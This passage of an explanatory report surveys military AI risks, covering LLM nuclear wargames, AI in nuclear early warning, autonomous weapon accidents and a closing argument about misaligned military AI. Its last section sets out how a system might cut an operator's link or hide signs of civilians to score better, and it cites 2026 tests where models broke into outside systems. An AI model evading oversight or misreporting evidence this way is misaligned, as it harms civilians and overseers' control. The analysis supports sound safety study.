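| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

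Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because of accidents, although it had already chosen a large nuclear campaign in one case and a final nuclear warning in the other.

Eight of the available actions were concessions of various sizes, and no model chose any of them during the tournament. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent reduced its own violence only 25% of the time.

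GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on the scenario. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline but in every game with one. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. In games without deadlines, the other models kept escalating once they learned that GPT-5.2 would hold back, and it lost every game against them. The cautious side in the strait could have the same problem, because the restraint that could end an accidental exchange could also encourage its opponent to attack deliberately.

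### Whether the models or the games cause escalation

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), by two analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, reports a very different result. AI players controlled two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in a border dispute and avoided war. They still avoided it when Red had extra tactical nuclear weapons. But when League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

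This suggests that models may escalate because they are told to win, not because they generally favour escalation. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a list, and League and Dawson don't know which difference mattered. They cite the researchers Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame escalation on training texts that contain much more about threats and deterrence than about calming a crisis.

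The largest test so far, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), has no opponent and no goal of winning. It gave eight models 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. It varied which country the model was advising and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend not escalating, threatening conventional or nuclear force, or using it.

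Depending on the model, between 8% and 23% of these answers recommended a nuclear option, nearly always a threat. Recommendations to use nuclear weapons made up less than 2% of each model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made none.

These results look much milder than Payne's, but part of the gap comes from counting answers instead of games. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model had a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, it would use them in about 28% of games, which is still far below Payne's 64–86%. The goal of winning probably explains some of the rest of the gap, as League and Dawson's result suggests. An opponent that also escalates could matter too, and the two studies mostly used different models.

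### What simulated crises can show about advice to leaders

A real leader would probably use a model as an adviser and could reject its advice. None of these simulations tested how often leaders would reject it, though the experiments on automation bias suggest that some would defer to the model. A government's system would also have its own instructions, secret documents and tools, so it might behave differently from the models in these studies.

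Simulations are more useful for finding faults, such as inconsistency, before anyone relies on a system. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, all five answers to the same escalation question matched only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A minister who asked only once would not see this inconsistency. But consistency doesn't guarantee restraint, since Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

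The advice also depended on the country. On average, models recommended nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The gap may partly reflect the countries' different nuclear policies, which the models sometimes cited, so it isn't necessarily a bias. The researchers had no answers from human experts for comparison, so they could not say which advice was too aggressive.

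Leaders might have more trouble noticing when advice leaves out an option. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 ended partly because President Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. The models in Payne's games never chose even a minor concession. If similar software prepared a president's list of options, such a deal might not be on it. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball similarly warns that commanders under pressure may get machine-written lists of options that neglect creative human solutions.

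Two nuclear-armed sides have never fought a nuclear war, so nobody can check a model's advice against the record of one. Good results on historical crises might also mislead, because a model that repeats history could do well on those and then fail in a new crisis. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, the AI playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

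### Threats to hidden nuclear forces

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack, so countries hide some of their weapons on submarines or on lorries that move around. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, describes how AI could weaken this protection by combining data from many sensors to find submarines.

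Suppose a country has ten mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 50% chance of finding and destroying each one. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. If AI raised the chance for each launcher to 90%, the chance of destroying all ten would be about 35%. Attacking would still be very risky, since at least one launcher would survive about two times in three.

But the country that owns the launchers doesn't know the attacker's odds, and fear alone may lead it to take risks. It could let junior commanders launch the weapons, or plan to fire at the first warning of an attack. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that experts convened by RAND worried that AI could lead countries to believe their forces were becoming vulnerable. The RAND paper from that project describes Status-6, a Russian nuclear drone meant to cross the ocean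 by itself after an attack on Moscow. The drone has to steer itself because communicating underwater is so difficult.

Submarines probably won't become easy to find soon, because software can only use what sensors detect, and sensors pick up very little from a small vessel in a large ocean. Launchers on land are probably at greater risk because satellites and drones can photograph them.

Automated weapons could also threaten nuclear forces by accident. Some satellites serve both conventional and nuclear forces. If an AI system authorized to attack satellites destroyed one of these to stop it guiding conventional missiles, the other side might think a nuclear attack was about to begin. A promise to keep AI out of nuclear command would not prevent this, because it would not apply to AI that attacks satellites.

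### False alarms in 1979 and 1983

In November 1979, someone loaded a training tape into an American warning computer, which showed a large Soviet missile attack. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that an AI system combining all the warning data would almost certainly have classified this as a real attack, because a good training tape contains the same signals a real attack would produce. Officers discovered the mistake by checking directly with the radar and satellite stations. Software could make the same check only if its designers gave it a separate connection to those stations.

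On 26 September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty when a satellite warning system indicated that five American missiles had been launched. According to Rodriguez, protocol required Petrov to report the launch to his superiors. He reported a false alarm instead. He thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he didn't fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed no missiles. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

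Petrov may not have prevented a nuclear war, though people often say he did, because he could not launch missiles himself and his superiors might also have waited for the radar. The incident still shows the value of having a person who can ask whether a reported attack makes sense.

Even a very good warning system gives mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a system detects every real attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, about 99.9% of its alarms are false. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, about 99% of alarms would still be false.

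In a crisis, a leader might think the chance of an attack that day was one in 100. An alarm from the original system would then seem 91% likely to be real. But if the true chance was one in 10,000, the alarm would be only 9% likely to be real. A leader's fear of the enemy can therefore affect whether they believe an alarm as much as the quality of the sensors does.

### Automatic nuclear threats

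The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand, or Perimeter, to ensure it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. According to *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), the system monitored for a nuclear attack. If it could not reach the leadership, it automatically gave an officer the authority to launch, but left the final decision to a person.

Schwartz and Horowitz worry that a country could use automation to threaten others as well as to defend itself. They asked British members of parliament and members of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack if NATO helped. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated it. A leader who threatens nuclear war against a nuclear-armed opponent may be bluffing, since carrying out the threat would be suicidal,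 but an automated launch wouldn't depend on the leader's willingness to go through with it at the last moment.

People answering a survey may not behave like a government in a real crisis. But the result helps explain why leaders might want to automate something so dangerous, and it fits the way RAND's players used autonomous settings to signal resolve. If both sides made such threats, neither could easily back down, and a false alarm could start the war the threats were meant to prevent.

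### Promises to keep people in charge

All nuclear-armed countries except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists new or repeated statements in 2026 from the United States, Russia and India. It also notes that the countries have not agreed on definitions and are not holding talks on how to apply the principle.

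A country could keep the promise and still leave its leader with only nominal control. Suppose software processes all the satellite and radar data, concludes that an attack is under way and recommends retaliation. A president makes the final decision, but all the information behind it comes from the software. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* explains that, in the past, having a human in the loop also meant that people verified and analysed what the warning systems reported. Petrov was doing this job, and the promises don't clearly protect it.

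It is hard to tell how much nuclear forces already use AI, because most of the details are secret. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say that nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence and office work, although the Pentagon is adding AI to the cyber defences of nuclear command systems. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that nuclear weapons systems are adopting AI without the necessary safeguards. Both could be right, because if nuclear uses of AI are a low priority, few people may be working on their safety.

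### How AI could prevent a war by mistake

AI could also make false alarms and panicked decisions less likely. Warning systems are already partly automated, and Agahi (2026) says in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. In Petrov's bunker, good software might have recognised the reflected sunlight or immediately shown that the radar had detected nothing.

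AI could also give leaders more time to decide whether to retaliate. Suppose a missile will land in 25 minutes, officers need the last five to carry out an order to retaliate, and analysts need 12 to assess the warning. The leader then has eight minutes to decide. If software cut the assessment to four minutes, the leader would have 16.

A faster assessment helps the leader only if the armed forces don't use the saved minutes to launch sooner. It must also be at least as reliable as the slower one, and someone should be able to check it against a source the software doesn't control. Otherwise, a false alarm like the one caused by the training tape would just reach the president earlier.

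Even 16 minutes is very little time to decide whether to start a nuclear war. A country whose weapons can survive an attack doesn't have to decide before the missiles land, so it can wait to see whether the warning is real. Getting rid of vulnerable missiles in fixed silos, or giving up plans to fire them on warning, could therefore give leaders far more time than better software would.

Better intelligence can also reassure a government that its rival isn't preparing to attack, but it may frighten the rival. Satellite images of mobile launchers sitting in their garages, for example, reassure the country watching but also show it where to aim. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, predicts that AI will improve both warning and targeting while creating new vulnerabilities that could lead to unintended nuclear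 escalation.

A few pictures a day may be enough to show that the launchers haven't left their base, whereas attacking them after they have scattered requires knowing where each one is within minutes. A government that wanted only reassurance could manage with the pictures, but its rival would have no reliable way to check that it was doing nothing more, because satellite images show how many missile silos a country has but not what a computer program is doing.

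## When an autonomous weapon attacks something nobody intended

Rivals can't see what a weapon's software will do, and sometimes its owners don't fully know either. Developers can test an autonomous weapon for years without encountering the conditions in which it attacks a friendly aircraft or a bus. An operational loss of control occurs when the weapon makes such an attack and nobody can stop it in time.

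*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) divides operators' control of a system into the ability to predict what it will do where they use it and the ability to correct it when it does something else. Either ability can partly make up for weakness in the other, but the worst accidents happen when operators have neither.

### How operators lose control

Image-recognition software learns from labelled pictures and works reliably only on scenes that resemble them. Suppose developers train a program to sort vehicles into tanks, lorries and cars, and a drone carrying it flies over a combine harvester. The program gives each category a score, say 4 for tank, 1 for lorry and 0 for car. A common formula turns these scores into percentages:

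confidence in "tank" = e^4 ÷ (e^4 + e^1 + e^0) = 54.6 ÷ 58.3 = 94%

The 94% means only that the harvester looks much more like a tank than like a lorry or a car. The three percentages have to add up to 100%, and the program has no category for harvesters. Developers can add a "none of these" category, but they have to train it on examples too, and nobody can photograph everything a drone might fly over in a war.

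Scharre describes a 2015 experiment in which a neural network labelled images that looked like static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence. Image recognition has improved a lot since then, but a high confidence score still doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The errors are also hard to anticipate because they differ from human ones. A commander knows that soldiers confuse vehicles at dusk or in smoke, but wouldn't expect a soldier to see an animal in static.

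The enemy will also try to cause such errors. They might break into the software, as two hackers did in 2015 when they took remote control of the brakes, steering and transmission of a car on the road. They might transmit false navigation signals so that a drone searches the wrong valley. Or they might exploit the weapon's normal behaviour without access to it. If a drone attacks every radar of a certain type, the enemy could place a cheap transmitter that imitates this radar beside the drone owner's camp.

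Small changes to an object can make image-recognition software misidentify it. In 2018 the computer scientist Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a classifier identified it as a speed-limit sign in most of the pictures they took from a moving car. A human driver would still have recognised the stop sign. The researchers had full access to the classifier, which makes such changes much easier to design. An enemy normally wouldn't have this access, but could get it by capturing a drone with readable software.

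If a weapon chooses the wrong target, nobody can correct the choice once its radio link is cut. Armed forces accept this risk mainly because enemies can jam radio links. Scharre compares two weapons that destroy radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, and its crew has to fire it at a known or likely radar. The Harpy, an Israeli drone, can circle for more than two and a half hours and attack a radar that its operators didn't know about, and they may be unable to call it back.

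Suppose both weapons mistake a civilian weather radar for a military one. The missile attacks the weather radar only if that radar is near the real target during those few minutes. The Harpy has hours to find one. Both weapons destroy themselves when they attack, so each can hit only one wrong target. A reusable drone with the same software and six missiles could hit six. The damage a fault can cause therefore depends on how quickly the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it has and how long it takes someone to stop it.

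### Accidents without a single cause

Operators can also lose control when several small faults combine. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of such accidents after studying the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant.

That accident began when moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but they needed a valve that someone had left closed, and a repair tag for other equipment hid the light that would have shown this. As the pressure rose, a relief valve opened and then stuck open, and its warning light failed too. All this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one, Scharre writes, and some of what they did in the meantime turned out to be wrong.

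Perrow argued that such accidents are "normal" in systems whose parts interact in more ways than anyone can foresee and are so tightly coupled that one failure causes the next before people can understand what is happening. Better equipment and training make accidents rarer, but given enough time, one will happen. Many modern weapons fit this description. An air defence battery combines radars, identification signals, software and radio links, and its crew may have a minute to make sense of them all. Unlike a power plant, it also faces an enemy trying to make it fail.

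A serious weakness of the theory is that it doesn't predict how often accidents happen. An "inevitable" accident could happen once a month or once in a thousand years. Airliners are also complex and tightly coupled, yet flying has become far safer since the 1970s. Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft carrier crews, argue that constant practice and prompt reporting of small mistakes can keep serious accidents very rare.

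But airlines learn from tens of millions of flights a year, and no enemy is trying to crash the planes. An armed force might first use a new autonomous weapon in large numbers on the opening day of a war, with little experience of it in real combat. The airlines' record shows how safe a complex system can become, but it is little help in judging how safe a new weapon is at the start.

### A thousand weapons with the same flaw

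Weapons of the same type usually run the same software, so they can all fail for the same reason. On their first deployment to the Pacific, a group of American F-22 fighters crossed the international date line, and their onboard computers shut down. Nobody had tested how the software would handle the crossing.

Suppose an army launches 1,000 autonomous drones in each operation. In one case, each drone has a 1% chance of attacking the wrong target, perhaps because of a damaged lens, and the failures are independent. In the other, all the drones share a software flaw that makes them attack the wrong target in certain conditions, such as low sun on wet roads. These conditions occur in 1% of operations.

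| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average wrong attacks per operation | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of no wrong attacks | 1 in 23,000 | 99% |
| Chance of 5 to 15 wrong attacks | 92% | 0 |
| Chance of 1,000 wrong attacks | practically 0 | 1% |

The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but the risks are very different. If failures are independent, commanders learn immediately that about ten drones will go wrong in each operation, and can decide whether that is acceptable. If the drones share a flaw, commanders have a 61% chance (0.99^50) of completing 50 operations without an error. They might reasonably conclude that the drones are safe, then lose control of all 1,000 in a later operation.

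Testing more drones doesn't necessarily reveal a shared flaw. If the army tests 100 drones on one day, it has a 63% chance of seeing at least one independent failure, but only a 1% chance of seeing the shared flaw. If it tests one drone on each of 100 days with different conditions, both chances are 63%. So to find shared flaws, the army needs to test in many different conditions, and it can't test in conditions that nobody has thought of.

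In real fleets, some failures affect a single drone and others affect many at once. Drones with different sensors or software versions are less likely to fail together. But when drones do share a flaw, engineers can correct it in the whole fleet once they understand it.

Scharre argues that people are less prone to mass failures, which is probably true of decisions they make independently. But people can share a flaw when they use the same outdated database, as the reviewers of the Minab target did, or have had the same training.

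### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, three days into the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait when an American Patriot battery shot it down. Both crew members died. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how many things had to go wrong:

1. As the jet began its descent, the Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from around the world, not just those that Iraq might have.
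2. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show.
3. The aircraft could also have identified itself through a simpler signal, but nobody had loaded the codes for it into the battery's equipment.
4. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery, so they lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them.
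5. The crew saw a missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide. They fired.

If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado when it turned. But they had learned to react quickly and trust the system. US Central Command found that the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told parliament that no single cause was to blame. The accident fits Perrow's theory.

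A person approved the launch, so the Patriot was not working as an autonomous weapon that night. But the crew had only nominal control, because almost all their information came from the system itself. When the Ministry of Defence calls the battery's operation "autonomous", it means that the crew were working without full links to headquarters.

The second shootdown came closer to a failure of an autonomous weapon. After the loss of the Tornado, the US Army kept its Patriots on standby to prevent automatic launches. On 2 April a battery falsely detected a ballistic missile, probably because of interference from other radars. The operator switched the battery from standby to ready to prepare for an attack. But the battery was in auto-fire mode, so it launched immediately. The operator either didn't know about this setting or had forgotten it.

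The Patriot missile hit an American F/A-18 fighter and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). Investigators never established why a missile fired at a false target hit a real aircraft. Scharre suggests that the fighter may just have been nearby when the missile began searching with its own sensor. The army had added standby as a precaution after the first accident, but it gave no protection once an operator moved the battery to ready without realising that this would make it fire.

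The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, explains why even a very reliable system could cause such accidents. During the invasion, the coalition flew 41,000 missions, while Patriots engaged only nine enemy missiles. The Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, or about 0.005% of friendly flights. But according to Scharre, they fired at only 11 targets in total, so the two engagements that killed friendly aircrew were 18% of the total. This share was high despite the low error rate per flight because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, the same kind of imbalance that makes most nuclear alarms false.

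The automation also protected people. The Defense Science Board judged that the Patriots had definitely stopped eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth. None of the nine caused damage or deaths. The board thought a largely automatic system would suit a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control and fixing the identification equipment, which had performed just as badly in exercises before the war.

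About 60 Patriot batteries were deployed, so a shared flaw could have killed many more aircrew. In training, Patriots had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft. The day after the Tornado's loss, an American F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot radar that had locked on to the F-16. Scharre argues that the deaths stopped at three because people recognised the problem and could halt the system. This is plausible, but the halt was not very effective, since the second shootdown happened ten days after the first.

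### The South African anti-aircraft gun

On 12 October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured 14 during an exercise at Lohatlha, an army training ground in South Africa. The gun, an Oerlikon GDF-005, had two 35 mm barrels and could aim itself using radar and a computer. It swung round and fired along a line of other guns and their crews.

In early 2008 the South African defence ministry blamed the accident on an undetected mechanical failure. Early news reports had suggested a software fault, and people still cite the accident as a case of a robot killing its operators. If the ministry is right, no software selected the soldiers as targets, and a powered gun without a computer could have caused the same accident. It is therefore poor evidence about AI or about machines that choose their own targets.

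The incident is better evidence of how little a human supervisor can do when a weapon works very fast. This type of gun has two barrels that each fire about 550 rounds a minute, or about 18 explosive shells a second between them. A supervisor who noticed the fault immediately and switched off the gun two seconds later would still have been too late to stop about 36 shells. Such a supervisor is formally on the loop, but can only limit the number of deaths.

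### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The UN panel's report on Libya describes events in March 2020, when forces of the UN-recognised government in Tripoli, backed by Turkey, were pursuing retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar. According to the panel, drones and autonomous weapons "such as" the Kargu-2, which has four rotors and carries an explosive charge, hunted these troops and their supply convoys.

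Many news outlets described this as the first killing by an autonomous weapon. But the panel mentioned the Kargu-2 alongside remotely piloted drones and other weapons, and it did not attribute any particular death to a Kargu-2. It also did not explain how it knew that the drones were attacking without a data link.

The head of STM, the Turkish company that makes the Kargu-2, said the drone can't attack unless an operator presses a button. STM had an obvious reason to say this after the bad publicity, though it had also advertised the drone's autonomous abilities. We can't tell who is right without the drones' data or testimony from the people who launched them.

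If the panel was right about the autonomous mode, the Libyan case would show that an armed force was willing to use such a weapon. It would still not be an example of lost control, because the reported victims were the enemy troops the operators wanted to attack.

### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case comes from Ukraine. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. It failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48.

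Nearly all that is known about the drone comes from Ukrainian investigators, officers and drone experts, as reported by The New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). According to the article, people programmed the drone to fly to this petrol station. Once it was close, its software was supposed to pick the exact target, most likely the propane tanks. The drone was one of about six flying together, and none transmitted radio signals.

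The individual findings support different parts of this account:

| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No control antennas and no radio signals | No pilot was steering by radio | The drone could have flown to fixed coordinates |
| A camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer | The drone could run image recognition | It could have used them only for navigation |
| Stored images of the terrain | The drone navigated by sight | Whether it also selected targets |
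| Readable code listing types of target | The software could select an object | Which object, if any, it had selected before the crash |

The code is the most important evidence, because the other findings would also fit a drone that flew to a preset location. The computer alone is weak evidence because it is widely available for a few hundred dollars, and Ukrainian intelligence found the same model in a Russian cruise missile, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Ukrainian officials said they could read the code because the Russians had not encrypted it.

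Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in publicising such cases, so outside confirmation matters. Reporters saw two other drones that had not exploded and photographed their computers, and Nvidia confirmed the computers' model. But the Times article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, as the independent Russian news outlet Meduza (2026) points out. So the evidence that Russia is flying drones of this type is stronger than the evidence about what this one did in its last seconds.

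Kateryna Bondar, the CSIS researcher, called the attack the first documented case in which a Russian drone with self-targeting AI killed civilians. There may have been earlier cases. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that the V2U drone had already attacked groups of people, including at markets. But an AI model wrote that summary, and it lacks the details needed to check whether a person had chosen those targets.

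It is also unclear how far the Russian operators lost control. They presumably did not plan for the armed drone to hit the wall, but they did send it to attack a civilian site, a petrol station in a city. Ukrainian air defence officials say that Russia has been testing its autonomous drones in the city against petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres. If the drone had reached the tanks and set them on fire, it might have killed just as many people.

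The unintended crash was also a failure of navigation. As far as anyone knows, the software didn't mistake the apartment building for a propane tank. One expert Kramer interviewed said the developers had trained the drone in virtual reality, so it might have been poor at avoiding real buildings, but this is speculation. A pilot watching live video might have seen the wall and pulled up, or might have crashed too, as many do.

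### How such failures differ from ordinary misses

Someone could reasonably object that these are ordinary weapon failures. The South African gun had a mechanical fault, the drone in Zaporizhzhia flew into a wall, and a person approved the attack on the Tornado. None of the cases clearly shows an autonomous weapon that worked as designed but attacked something it had mistaken for a target. Weapons under full human control have also long hit hospitals, weddings and friendly troops.

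CNA (2018) argued on similar grounds that international talks should focus less on human control and more on reducing attacks on unintended targets. Some experts Kramer cites go further and think weapons should be required to have AI. Unlike an artillery shell, a weapon with a camera could at least check what is below before it strikes.

Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose that in an operation of 1,000 attacks, people would attack the wrong target in 5%, or 50, while autonomous weapons would have independent failures in 1%, or 10. Suppose the autonomous weapons also share a flaw that, when it appears, sends all 1,000 to wrong targets. They would still make fewer errors on average unless the flaw appeared in more than about 4% of operations, which would be a terrible record for any weapon. The objection is therefore strong if the only aim is to reduce the average number of errors.

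But nobody has reliable figures for this calculation. Ordinary failures show up in tests and early use, while the chance of a rare shared flaw is very hard to estimate in advance. The average also treats 1,000 wrong attacks in one afternoon the same as 20 wrong attacks in each of 50 operations. When the attacks are spread out, people can investigate and stop after the first 20. A thousand at once could destroy an army's own front line or, in a crisis, start a war. An error repeated across a fleet is therefore different from most human error, even if this rarely happens.

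An attack can also go wrong over a much larger area when the weapon searches for its own target. A guided bomb that misses by up to 20 metres lands within a circle of about 1,260 square metres around a point that someone chose, and planners can check that circle for homes and schools before the attack. A drone that searches a square of five by five kilometres could hit the wrong thing anywhere in 25 million square metres. That area is about 20,000 times as large, and planners can't check all of it as thoroughly.

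Finally, many autonomous weapons can't be recalled. Artillery shells can't be either, but they land within a minute or two, so there is less time for the situation to change. A drone may keep searching for targets for hours after a ceasefire has begun or after its operators have found a fault in its software.

Being able to intervene after launch sometimes saves people when the target was chosen wrongly. Scharre recounts that on 17 April 1999 the crew of an American F-15E attacked what they believed was a radar in Serbia, using coordinates from their headquarters and a bomb that they steered by video. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and they saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the bomb into an empty field. An autonomous weapon could have done the same only if its developers had designed it to recognise a church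 and turn away.

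## Could military AI act against its operators?

The Patriot batteries and the drone in Zaporizhzhia hit unintended targets, but nothing suggests that they were working around their operators' limits. A misaligned system, meaning one that pursues aims or uses methods its operators do not want, might do so. For example, it might ignore an order to stop, or break into another system to get something it needs. In 2026, AI models broke into outside systems during tests at several companies. No armed force has publicly reported a similar case.

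### The argument step by step

The argument that military AI could turn on its operators has five steps:

1. An armed force gives a capable AI system an objective, such as destroying an enemy's air defences, and lets it choose how.
2. The system ends up pursuing something slightly different, because its developers specified the objective badly or because it learned the wrong one in training.
3. Anyone who stops or restricts the system makes it less likely to achieve that objective.
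4. The system can work this out and find a way around the restriction, so it does.
5. It has access to weapons, or to the data and orders that people rely on when they use weapons, so people may die before anyone regains control.

None of these steps requires the software to hate anyone or to value its own survival. The second step is common in AI research. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the example of a program that was trained to race boats but learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

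The third and fourth steps are easier to see with numbers. Suppose planning software proposes ten targets, and its operator would reject three of them because civilians are nearby. The software can obey, cut the operator's link or hide the signs of civilians. Its score depends on the rule its developers chose:

| Scoring rule | Obeys | Cuts the link | Hides the civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point per target destroyed | 7 | 10 | 10 |
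| The same, minus 20 for cutting the link | 7 | −10 | 10 |
| 1 point per approved target destroyed | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| The same, minus 20 if an auditor finds hidden evidence | 7 | 0 | 10 − 20 × chance of discovery |

Penalising one method leaves the others available, so the developers have to anticipate each one. Even under the last rule, obeying is the best strategy only if auditors would find the hidden evidence more than 15% of the time.

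Real models don't use such a table. Developers train them on huge numbers of tasks and strengthen whatever behaviour scores well, so a model may acquire a habit of finishing tasks in any way that works. The argument then depends on how strong this habit is and whether training has also taught the model to stop when told to. Nobody can yet guarantee that training will teach this, but if developers could teach it reliably, an order to stop would no longer get in the way of the model's objective, and the third step would fail.

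### The drone that "killed its operator"

In 2023 a story spread that seemed to show all five steps happening in a US Air Force simulation. It came from Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, who spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in Britain. Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* quotes him as saying that the drone killed its operator because the operator was keeping it from its objective. He said that when its trainers took away points for that, the drone destroyed the communication tower the operator used to hold it back.

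No such simulation took place. On 2 June the society added a notice that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and had described a thought experiment from outside the military, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that the simulation had happened, and Hamilton said the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

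The story is therefore not evidence of how drones behave. As a thought experiment, it illustrates the same problem as the second row of the table, where penalizing one method leaves another available. Hamilton added that nobody would need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible, but its plausibility depends on the kind of software flying the drone.

### What a drone's image recogniser lacks

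The guidance kits on Ukrainian FPV drones only follow an object in the camera image. The software doesn't represent the operator, the radio link or the possibility of someone calling off the attack, so it can't plan to stop anyone from doing so. If the link fails, the drone continues its attack because it has no other instructions.

To do what Hamilton described, the software would have to register that a person could stop it, predict that destroying a tower would prevent that, and be able to attack towers. A fairly simple program could find the method by trial and error, but only in a simulator whose developers had made the tower destructible and routed the operator's orders through it. The program might need thousands of attempts, and no real drone gets that many.

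A general-purpose language model doesn't need those attempts, because it has learned from its training texts what radio towers do and how armies pass on orders. It can also plan many steps ahead, write code and operate other software. The argument therefore applies mainly to such models.

People often confuse the two kinds of software. According to Ukrainian investigators, the Zaporizhzhia drone was going where people had sent it. It had no link through which anyone could have told it to stop, so it did not disobey an order. Yet *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026), an opinion article, asks readers to imagine armed AI agents escaping their armies' constraints, then cites the drone as a case where this is already happening.

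The distinction may not last. The Russian freelancers who used Claude to write swarm software planned to put a small language model on each drone. A model that small would probably plan poorly, but drones' onboard computers keep improving.

### General-purpose models in military work

In 2024, the US Department of Defense began using Claude in connection with military operations, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that Claude was the first model on the Pentagon's classified networks and that the military used it in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Claude's exact role in the raid is not public. Inside Maven, Claude sorted and analysed intelligence, and it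 helped suggest and rank targets in Iran.

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes" and in March 2026 designated the company a supply-chain risk. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that a judge blocked one such designation in August. A month later an appeals court upheld a separate one. By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, according to a BBC report carried by Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

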